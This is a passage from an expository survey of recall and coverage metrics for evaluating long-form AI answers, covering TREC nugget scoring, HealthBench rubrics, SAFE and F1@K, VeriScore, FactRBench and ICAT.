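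The allowance for an okay nugget can therefore offset the nugget's length, but the nugget can't raise recall. The $F_\beta$ formula combines precision and recall with β = 5, which gives recall five times the importance of precision. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) reprints the official 2003 formula, which has the same allowance and β. The 2004 track kept the allowance but lowered β to 3, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

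The assessor listed six nuggets for Reeve, three of them vital: his acting career, his accident, and his treatment. One system's answer covered the first two and an okay nugget about his activism, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The answer was only about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1. The table compares it with two invented answers of 1,200 characters, one covering the same three nuggets and the other also covering his treatment.

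| | Recall | Precision | F (β = 5) | F (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answer, 170 characters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Same nuggets, 1,200 characters | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| One more vital nugget, 1,200 characters | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

At β = 5, adding a thousand characters of padding lowers the score by five points, while including one more vital nugget raises it by far more. If precision and recall had equal weight, the short answer would easily score higher.

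Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary but gives two reasons for favouring recall: length is only a crude stand-in for precision, and the assessors cared most about content. Before making their lists, the assessors had rated each answer from 0 to 10 for content and for organization. Their two favourite systems wrote about 940 and 1,120 characters per answer, and their two least favourite wrote 85 and 34. Length alone didn't earn high ratings, since the system with the longest answers got middling to poor ones.

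Because the scoring weighted recall so heavily, a very simple method did well in the 2003 evaluation. Hildebrandt and colleagues report that the research company BBN tested a baseline that collected up to 1,000 sentences mentioning the person or thing in question and removed some of the repetition. It scored 0.493, far above the median of 0.192, and only BBN's own more sophisticated entries beat it, the best scoring 0.555. That top entry averaged 2,059 characters per answer, while the MIT system from Hildebrandt's team averaged 620 and scored 0.309. At β = 1, the two systems scored almost the same.

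The human judgements were also noisy. The MIT team submitted the same answers three times, and the assessors gave its answer to "Who is Alger Hiss?" 0.671 once and zero twice. An answer got zero whenever the assessor found no vital nugget in it, however many okay nuggets it had. With 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by about 0.1 before NIST could be 95% confident that one system was better.

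These scores treat false and irrelevant statements alike, since both affect the score only through the length they add. If the actual answer about Reeve had added that he was born in Canada (he was born in New York), its score would not have changed, because the answer would still have been well within its length allowance.

### Nuggets made by a language model

TREC brought nuggets back in 2024 for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system finds. The organizers took 301 questions from the logs of the Bing search engine and limited answers to 400 words. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, which carried enslaved people across the Atlantic.

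Writing a nugget list by hand took a NIST assessor about two and a half hours per question. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, automated the process with a system called AutoNuggetizer. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and worked as follows:

1. A separate tool, UMBRELA, uses a language model to pick out the documents that are at least related to the question.
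2. GPT-4o reads these documents in batches and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each of 1 to 12 words, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the system keeps the top 20.
4. For each answer to the question, GPT-4o decides whether the answer fully supports, partly supports or does not support each nugget.

"Support" here means only that the answer contains the nugget, not that a source backs it up.

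The system calculates six scores from these verdicts. "All" counts every nugget equally, "Vital" counts only the vital ones, and "Weighted" gives an okay nugget half the weight of a vital one. Each has an ordinary version, in which partial support earns half a point, and a strict version, in which it earns nothing. The official score was Vital Strict.

Pradeep and colleagues publish two sets of verdicts on one answer to the question about African rulers. For one set, GPT-4o made the list and judged the answer. For the other, a NIST assessor edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted and then judged the answer without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. These are the scores that follow from each set:

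| | GPT-4o alone | NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| All Strict | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Vital | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Vital Strict | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Weighted | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Weighted Strict | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The official score was more than twice as high when GPT-4o both wrote the list of nuggets and judged the answer. The lists differed, and so did the judging. Both lists had a nugget about rulers taking captives to forts on the coast, but the answer mentions only the coast. GPT-4o accepted that as a match, and the assessor did not.

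GPT-4o was generally a stricter judge than the assessors, but not for this answer. When both worked from the same edited lists, the assessors found full support for 35.6% of nuggets and GPT-4o for 27.2%. GPT-4o judged many more nuggets to be partially supported.

Errors on single questions matter less when ranking systems because they partly cancel out. Pradeep and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the 2024 report, which covers 45 sets of answers to 21 questions, the tau between the automatic and mostly manual rankings was 0.783. In the 2025 study, which used 36 questions, it was 0.887, so the two methods ordered about 94% of pairs of systems the same way. Tau was lower, at 0.727, on another 20 questions for which the assessors wrote their lists from scratch.

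Rankings on individual questions agreed much less, with an average tau of 0.490 across the 36 questions. The average rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o judged the answers using the assessors' edited lists, so some of the disagreement came from the lists. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method can compare systems but is not good enough to diagnose individual answers.

Both papers state that these scores measure only recall, and the 2024 report adds that it does not consider hallucinations. The scores also have no length allowance. Longer answers tended to contain more vital nuggets, and only the 400-word limit kept systems from exploiting this.

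Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that nuggets come from a pool of documents assumed to contain whatever a reader would need. But even a complete list of nuggets would not include false statements that a model invents later.

### Rubrics and errors that nobody listed

A rubric is a more flexible version of a nugget list. Besides facts, it can ask for things like a clear explanation or a question about the patient's symptoms, and each criterion can be worth a different number of points. HealthBench is the best-known example in medicine. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe how it works. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each of about 5,000 conversations, with every criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. A judge model checks the criteria one by one, and the score is

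$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total points of all criteria with positive points}}$$

If all criteria had positive points, this metric would measure weighted recall. Criteria with negative points describe things an answer should not do, so they can penalize errors, but only those the doctor thought of while writing the rubric.

Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question gives 8 points for the ulcer warning, 6 for the daily limit, 5 for the naproxen warning and 3 for taking the drug with food. It also takes off 9 points if the answer says ibuprofen and naproxen are safe together. An answer with everything but the naproxen warning scores 17/22, or 0.77. If it also calls the combination safe, its score drops to 8/22, or 0.36. If it instead says ibuprofen is safe for newborns, which is also false and dangerous, its score stays at 0.77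 because the rubric doesn't mention newborns.

Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks: HealthBench, its professional version and LiveMedBench, which uses cases from online medical consultations. Another model then inserted a single error into a copy of each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed warnings and invented studies. After automatic checks on the edits, the study had more than 6,300 pairs of answers. Each benchmark's own judge model then used that benchmark's rubric to score both answers in a pair.

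Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error in the altered answer could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and the altered answer suggested aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children.

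On all three benchmarks, the two answers most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues summarize the results as the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half. A perfect rubric would get 1, and one that ignored the errors would get 0.5. HealthBench did best with 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because its rubrics average only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench.

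Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, even though every reviewer who saw one said it could affect the patient's care. An answer can contain many numbers, and a doctor writing a rubric can't anticipate every possible error in them. The rubrics did better when an answer told someone with worrying symptoms to wait, because a rubric for such a question usually includes a criterion for advising the person to see a doctor.

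The inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, and nobody checked o3's original answers for errors. An error in the original wouldn't explain the ties, though, because the altered copy contained the same error plus a new one. Ties were also the most common result when two other judge models graded a set of HealthBench pairs, so the choice of judge was not the main problem.

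### Negative criteria and separate checks

HealthBench and HealthBench Professional already have negative criteria, so adding a few more is unlikely to fix this. A broader criterion such as "the answer contains no factual errors" covers every error in principle, but the judge model has to find the errors using its own knowledge. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared correct medical answers with false ones that other models had found hard to detect. With a general rubric like this, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 0.397 on the same 0-to-1 measure, worse than guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.641. With detailed rubrics that named the relevant facts, they scored 0.736 and 0.792.

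The model that wrote those detailed rubrics could see the research behind the correct answer, an advantage that few real rubrics have. The rubrics also averaged almost 29 criteria per question. When the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts, GPT-4.1's score on the difficult cases fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Another option is to add a criterion for each known type of error. On a subset of HealthBench, these criteria detected 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments. But the judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

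A precision metric needs no such list because it checks every claim. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied and ran a simplified version of SAFE, a metric that checks claims with web searches. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, so a hospital using it would have many warnings to sort through. Without an independent check, nobody knows how many of those flagged claims were real errors.

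Some benchmarks keep the content score and add a separate check of citations. In the 2024 TREC evaluation, systems had to link each sentence of an answer to passages that supported it, and NIST assessed those links separately from the nuggets. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests systems that search the web and write long reports. It gives one score for report quality, which covers comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, and another for how often the cited web pages support the statements that cite them. Citation checks catch a report that misrepresents its sources, but they can miss a false statement that has no citation.

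*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) combines the two approaches, starting with precision. It checks that an answer's claims have support, and adds a rubric for each question listing the information a full answer should cover.

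## Can recall be estimated by counting true claims?

To score answers against a rubric or a list of nuggets, someone first has to write one for each question. In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed estimating recall without either, by counting the true claims in an answer and comparing the total with the number a reader would want. Their method was the first widely used way of adding recall to a precision metric. It consists of a set of questions called LongFact, an automatic checker called SAFE, and a score called F1@K.

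### LongFact and SAFE

GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 LongFact questions, which cover 38 topics. Half the questions are about concepts and half are about particular people, places and things. They include requests for an overview of the International Monetary Fund and for what is known about the Antarctic Treaty. Wei and colleagues wanted questions specific and niche enough to make models make mistakes. They also told the models to give as many details and examples as possible, according to *FactAlign* (2024), a later paper that used the same instruction.

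SAFE stands for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It uses a language model to do four things:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Remove claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Run a series of Google searches on each remaining claim and decide from the results whether it is supported.

Because of the third step, an answer about the Eiffel Tower gets no credit for adding that the Nile is in Egypt.

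Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies, which people had already labeled. SAFE agreed with 72% of the human labels. The abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models* reports that SAFE was right in 76 of a random sample of 100 disagreements, and that it cost less than a twentieth as much as the human annotators. If that sample is typical, about 7% of all the claims are disagreements that SAFE got wrong. The true error rate is probably higher, because the test could not detect claims that SAFE and the annotators both got wrong. The test also covered only biographies, although LongFact covers a much wider range of topics.

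### How F1@K works

Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $N$ the number of other claims. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, or zero if the answer has no supported claims.

Suppose a short answer about the Antarctic Treaty makes 20 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 100 claims, 80 of them supported. With K = 64, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 20/64, so it scores 0.48. The long answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89. With K = 20, both answers have a recall of 1, so the short answer scores 1 and the long one still scores 0.89.

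| K | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The two answers tie at K = 25. Researchers have used all three larger values on LongFact. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) used 32, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 64, and *FactAlign* used 100. Part of the difference may come from how each team splits answers into claims, but a published F1@K means little unless K is published with it.

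The formula becomes simpler if $T$ is the total number of claims. For an answer that has not yet reached the target,

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

This is the F1 of a search engine that returns $T$ documents and finds $S$ of the $K$ relevant ones. F1@K therefore again measures overlap, but with an imaginary list of $K$ facts that is assumed to include every true claim. Once an answer has $K$ true claims, its score depends only on its precision, so more true claims help only by raising precision.

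Wei and colleagues describe K as the length that people prefer, but Jafari and colleagues report that its value was the median number of claims in the answers of a collection of models. This choice is convenient, but the usual length of models' answers can be quite different from the length readers want.

### VeriScore

Song and colleagues kept F1@K but changed which claims count. They found that SAFE's splitter extracted everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". The splitter also turned one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

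The VeriScore metric counts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify it in the real world. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, skipping opinions, fiction and advice. It is also given up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name as it extracts each claim. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a judge model decides from up to ten results whether every part of the claim is supported.

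Three people compared the claims that the two methods extracted from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. Their instructions were to favor lists with more verifiable content and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. But verifiable claims aren't always the ones a reader needs. VeriScore might skip "Take ibuprofen with food" because it is advice, yet count the remark that ibuprofen comes as a gel.

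VeriScore also has no relevance check. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's check on 211 claims from five texts, it removed 11% of them, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. The researchers also hadn't seen models go off topic as in the Eiffel Tower example, so they saw little reason to keep the check.

K is the median number of verifiable claims in the answers of all the models tested, calculated separately for each type of question. It is 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 11 for user requests to ChatGPT, and 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers. The median counts false claims as well as true ones, so an answer with the median number of claims gets full recall only if all of them are true.

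Adding recall changed the rankings a lot. Among 16 models on LongFact, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest precision, 90.8%, but came 13th by VeriScore because its answers averaged only ten sentences. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a very small model, had the lowest precision, 64.4%, but it averaged about 22 sentences per answer and came 12th. The formula would have the same effect on newer models. Many readers would prefer the short answers to long ones in which a third of the claims lack support.

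### What a fixed target gets wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriFact* that a K chosen without regard to the question can misrepresent coverage. "What is the daily limit for ibuprofen?" might need two claims, so with K = 32 a perfect answer would have a recall of 0.06. A question about the causes of a world war might need a hundred claims, but an answer with 32 true ones would get full recall.

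Choosing K by question type helps only partly. On FreshQA, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo had slightly higher precision than DBRX-Instruct (68.4% against 66.1%), but its VeriScore was 20 points lower because its answers averaged 1.7 sentences and DBRX's averaged 4.3. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer answers and that it is debatable whether longer is always better.

A K based on the median also depends on which models are compared. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of biographies with several values of K. The median was 29 when they took it from a single model, and 5 when the pool included several versions of a model that answered in a few words. For the same biographies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F1@K was 0.331 with K = 29 and 0.442 with K = 5.

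An even bigger problem is that any true claim counts as one the reader wanted. In the ibuprofen example from the start, if K is set to 10 to match the pharmacist's ten facts, Answer A's five true claims give it a recall of 0.5, though it covers only three of the facts. Answer B gets full recall, though it never mentions kidney disease or asthma. Its score would be the same if its 16 supported claims were all about the history and packaging of ibuprofen.

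In practice, counting supported claims can credit irrelevant ones. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model that Amatya and colleagues tested wrote that it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. VeriScore counted claims such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens" as supported. Among models that wrote full answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

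When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general factual questions. Those figures are upper limits, because in a sample, human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals. SAFE's relevance check had the same weakness. Without a filter, off-topic claims count toward recall, but the filters tried so far also remove claims that belong in the answer.

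An answer can also reach K by repeating claims. VeriScore twice counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, because the second copy had a typo. A filter like Core could remove most repeats, but F1@K has no such step, so padding an answer with trivial claims can raise both precision and recall until the answer reaches K.

F1@K also depends more on how the answer is split. Cutting Answer B's supported text into 24 claims instead of 16 barely changed its F1 with the pharmacist's list, but with K = 24 it raises F1@K from 0.73 to 0.92. Splitters are also not very consistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

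Some of the claims are also faulty. Liu and colleagues had four people check 451 claims extracted by SAFE's splitter, and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of those were missing a condition. For example, one answer included the claim that gold could lose 20–50% of its value if people stopped wanting it as jewelry. The splitter kept the fall in price but left out the condition, so a judge checking the shortened claim would be looking for evidence of something that isn't in the answer.

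Finally, F1@K doesn't show what is missing from an answer. With K = 64, the short answer about the Antarctic Treaty falls 44 claims short, but those 44 claims don't correspond to particular facts, so a developer can't tell whether the answer left out the treaty's purpose or just some minor dates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which uses the score with K = 32, describes its recall as measuring claims against a "fixed quota" rather than as coverage of a reference answer.

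### Why counting is still useful

Despite these problems, F1@K has a large practical advantage because it works on any question without a reference list. To build a benchmark with reference lists, Liu and colleagues had to discard questions with too many legitimate answers, such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" No one could write a complete list of facts for that question, but a grader can still count the true claims in an answer.

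Counting also makes more sense when the user has asked for as much detail as possible, as in LongFact. An answer with 60 distinct, relevant and true claims follows that instruction better than one with 20. The argument for counting is much weaker for an ordinary question, where the user may want a few sentences.

The score also removes the advantage that precision gives to very short answers, which is why *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports it. An answer consisting of one true claim has an F1@64 of 0.03. A refusal has no supported claims and scores zero, unless the evaluator removes refusals first.

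A poor choice of K may not matter much for ranking models, since Wei and colleagues found that rankings were relatively stable once K was large enough. This happens because $2S/(T+K)$ is close to $2S/K$ when K is much larger than the number of claims in any answer. The ranking is then almost the same as a ranking by the number of true claims, and increasing K further barely changes it. The stability therefore doesn't show that the number of true claims is a good measure of coverage.

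Amatya and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions they had trained to be more factual. As K rose from 5 to 29, every model's score on biographies fell, most by about 0.11, but the order of the six never changed. On general factual questions, the only change in order was between two models whose scores were within a few thousandths of each other.

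This was a fairly easy test, because five of the six models wrote biographies of similar length, averaging between 23 and 30 claims. The sixth averaged less than one claim and ranked last every time. K matters more when lengths differ, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen. If K had been low enough for every answer to reach it, only precision would have counted, and GPT-3.5-turbo would almost certainly have scored higher than Qwen.

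Even with a stable order, K can change a study's conclusions. With K = 20, one of the trained models beat the original on biographies by 0.017 after the relevance filter, a statistically significant gain. When Amatya and colleagues added another model to the pool, the median rose to 23, and with K = 23 the gain was no longer significant. They kept K at 20 so that adding one model would not change the other models' results.

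### Who uses it now

F1@K is still common in research. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations, uses K = 32 for long answers to questions based on Wikipedia pages, and Li and colleagues at Baidu use the same value on that test. *FactReasoner* (2025) also uses F1@K. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines for a new way of checking long answers.

The main practical complaint has been slow scoring. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that metrics such as VeriScore can take more than 100 seconds to score one answer. They trained a small model to extract and check all the claims together, using evidence from Google.

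*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses VeriScore's verdicts without choosing a K, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. The count still gives credit for unwanted claims, but readers can see how much of a model's score comes from accuracy and how much from length, and decide how many claims are enough.

OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucination charts cover LongFact questions but show neither F1@K nor the number of supported claims. The hallucination rates with web browsing ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%.

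## How far does a recall score depend on who wrote the list of expected facts?

F1@K works without a reference list, but it can't identify which facts are missing from an answer. To do that, a metric needs a list of expected facts for every question. Researchers have built these lists from other models' answers, people's answers, and documents found by a search engine. A model's recall can vary greatly with the kind of list used, even when its precision barely changes.

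### Lists from models and from people

Liu and colleagues used two of these sources in FactRBench, the benchmark they published with VeriFact. Of its 1,096 questions, 649 come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and 447 come from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. The Reddit questions all date from after January 2024, later than the training data of the models tested.

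The chatbot questions came without good answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3.1-405B answer each one. VeriFact split the answers into claims and checked them against Google results, and the supported claims became the reference list. For the Reddit questions, the list came from answers people had written. Each question had at least two answers of 70 words or more with over 35 upvotes, and the average was 2.83 answers per question. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then judged which reference facts each tested answer entailed.

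VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE's method. Three language models check for claims that have lost a condition or a point of comparison, and for causes and sequences missing from the claims. A model then rewrites the faulty claims and adds the missing ones. On answers that are especially hard to split into claims, GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's. Reference lists need this repair too, because if a listed fact has lost its condition, an answer might have to state something untrue to cover it.

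These are the results for eight of the twelve models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken:

| | Helped write the model list? | Precision, chatbot questions | Recall, chatbot questions | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 83.3% | 69.4% | 75.4% | 15.9% |
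| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-123B | No | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 73.4% | 58.0% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 77.8% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o's recall is 77.1% on the chatbot questions and 16.5% on the Reddit questions, while its precision falls only from 85.1% to 80.7%. GPT-4o helped write the list of expected facts for the chatbot questions, which probably raised its recall there. But recall falls by almost the same proportion for models that wrote none of that list. Mistral-7B's recall, for example, falls from 52.0% to 12.8%.

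A clean test of the lists would score the same answers against both kinds, but these two lists cover different questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to people's answers being far more varied than models' answers, which makes the combined list harder to cover.

The size of the model-written lists supports this explanation. Each of the four models contributed about 72 facts, which makes roughly 285 per question if nobody merged the duplicates. GPT-4o makes about 84 claims per answer, so to cover 77% of such a list, each claim would have to cover two or three entries on average. The lists therefore probably repeat many facts, because the four models gave similar answers. A fact that all four mention would count up to four times, so the score would reward agreement with other chatbots. The Pyramid method also gives more weight to facts that several people mention, but that weighting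 is intentional.

Liu and colleagues warn that the scores of the four models in the pool may be inflated. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the inflation. Llama-3.1-405B supplied about 27% of the expected facts. If it got credit for all of those, its recall on the other models' facts was about 57%, compared with its published 68.4%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's recall falls to about 69%.

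Over all 1,096 questions, Qwen2.5-32B beats Llama-3.1-405B on precision, 82.8% to 76.5%, but loses on recall, 44.1% to 46.1%. Llama's lead in recall comes entirely from the list it helped write. On Reddit, Qwen is ahead on recall as well. A reversal between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B is more convincing, because neither model was in the pool and Mistral-7B has higher precision and lower recall on both lists, although the differences on Reddit are under two points.

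Human answers also have problems as a source of expected facts. VeriFact found support for about 69% of the claims in the Reddit answers, compared with 85% of those in GPT-4o's answers to the chatbot questions. Some of the unsupported claims may be mistakes, and others may be specialist knowledge that a web search can't confirm. The paper leaves unclear whether these claims stayed on the list of expected facts. Its main text gives 64 reference facts per Reddit answer, but its appendix gives 44, which is about the number that passed the check. If the unsupported claims stayed, models got lower recall scores for omitting statements that the evaluators couldn't verify.

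A list of expected facts can still expose a failure that precision misses. One user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, which was true at the time (a 2025 executive order has since made English official). The answer's precision was 100%, but it never explained why. Its recall was 33.7%, because the reference list included reasons such as the concern that an official language would exclude immigrants.

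### Lists from documents

Jafari and colleagues build their lists from documents, so no model has to answer the question first. The pages come from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact. A language model extracts the facts, a program merges the duplicates, and a judge model then rates each fact's importance so that the researchers can drop the least important ones or give them less weight.

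Even when a model extracts the facts, whoever wrote its instructions has decided what counts as a good fact. Here, the instructions were to prefer facts that provide "new insights or something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. For a question about ibuprofen, that could favor an odd detail about the drug's discovery over the fact that it lowers a fever.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 requests from LongForm, a dataset in which a language model wrote requests to match existing web texts. The reference lists averaged 11.4 facts for biographies, 7.4 for LongFact and 10.2 for LongForm. The table also gives the number of claims each model made per reference fact.

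| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: precision | 8.0% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Biographies: recall | 5.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Biographies: claims per fact | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| LongFact: precision | 35.9% | 34.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 38.6% | 28.6% |
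| LongFact: recall | 30.3% | 31.8% | 34.7% | 37.9% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| LongFact: claims per fact | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| LongForm: precision | 22.7% | 27.7% | 20.1% | 20.7% | 33.4% | 24.5% |
| LongForm: recall | 5.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| LongForm: claims per fact | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. All six models do so on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six score higher on recall, and Gemini's recall is almost 16 points above its precision. Whether precision or recall looks like the models' weak point depends partly on the questions and the lists of expected facts.

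Precision also depends on the retrieved documents, because the judge checks each claim against the same pages that supplied the list. That probably explains why precision on biographies is only 6% to 14%. GPT-4o-mini made about 28 claims per biography. If the retrieved pages contained little more than the 11 facts on the list, they would not have supported most of those claims, even if the claims were true.

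FactRBench includes a stored copy of the web pages used as evidence, so that later researchers can repeat the test under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues compared these pages with a live Google search on a sample of Qwen2.5-32B's answers to chatbot questions. The stored pages supported 60% of the claims, compared with 76% for the live search.

On LongFact, GPT-4o-mini made about 38 claims per answer and Gemini about 60, but both covered only a little over three of the roughly seven reference facts. Covering one more fact would raise an answer's recall by about 14 points on a list that short, but by less than half a point on one of FactRBench's model-written lists.

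On LongForm, the models made between 14 and 32 claims per answer but covered, on average, less than one of about ten reference facts. It seems unlikely that all six models left out nearly everything important, so the retrieved pages may often have been about something slightly different from the request. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting evidence can distort recall.

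Using more documents should reduce the risk of a poor list, but scoring then takes more computation. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) defines recall against either a single reference text or a whole collection, but uses only the single text in its experiments because the collection would take too much computation.

### Topics instead of facts

A list of topics is easier to agree on than a list of facts. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *ICAT*, give the example of someone who asks whether coffee is good for health. An answer that describes only the benefits could have perfect precision. ICAT would give it a low coverage score, because a list of topics for that question would include the risks. The score is

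$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{topics that at least one supported claim addresses}}{\text{all topics on the list}}$$

Unsupported claims don't count toward coverage, so a model can't raise this score by inventing something about each topic. ICAT then combines coverage with precision using the $F_\beta$ formula.

The pharmacist's ten facts about ibuprofen fit into four topics: what it does, how to take it, what not to combine it with, and who should avoid it. Answer A addresses the first two, so its coverage is 0.5, while its recall on the list of facts is 0.3. Answer B addresses all four, so its coverage is 1.0, even though it omits the warnings about kidney disease and asthma. One claim is enough to cover a topic, so coverage is more lenient than recall and can be high despite a dangerous omission.

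ICAT has three versions, which lets researchers compare human-written and model-written topic lists on the same questions. In ICAT-M, people wrote the topics and labeled which web pages cover each one. The program finds a page that supports a claim and assigns that page's topics to the claim. ICAT-S keeps the human-written topics but uses a language model to match claims to them. In ICAT-A, a language model writes up to ten topics per question and matches claims to them.

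The test used 50 search queries from TREC, each with three to eight human-written topics. Three crowd workers per answer marked which topics it covered, and they agreed closely with one another. The table gives the correlation between each version's coverage scores and the workers' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Llama-3.1-70B did the matching in the last two versions.

| | Topics | Matching | Correlation, stored web pages | Correlation, live web search |
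|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT-M | Human | Human page labels | 0.196 | 0.216 |
| ICAT-S | Human | Language model | 0.489 | 0.612 |
| ICAT-A | Language model | Language model | 0.500 | 0.623 |

Replacing the human topics with a model's topics made almost no difference, but changing the matching method made a large one, probably because a web page can cover several topics while a claim taken from it concerns only one. The first result is the best evidence that a machine-written list can replace a human one, though it applies to broad topics, which are much easier to guess than individual facts. The correlations are also moderate, since at 0.5 the automatic scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the human scores.

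### Finding the missing facts

Matching is harder with a list of facts, because an answer can express the same fact in many ways. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of finding what an answer leaves out. They assume that a set of background texts contains all the key information, and define recall as the share of relevant facts in those texts that the answer covers.

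1. The first method splits the answer and the texts into claims, drops the irrelevant ones, and has a language model decide which claims entail which others. A fact from the texts is missing if no claim in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other claims.
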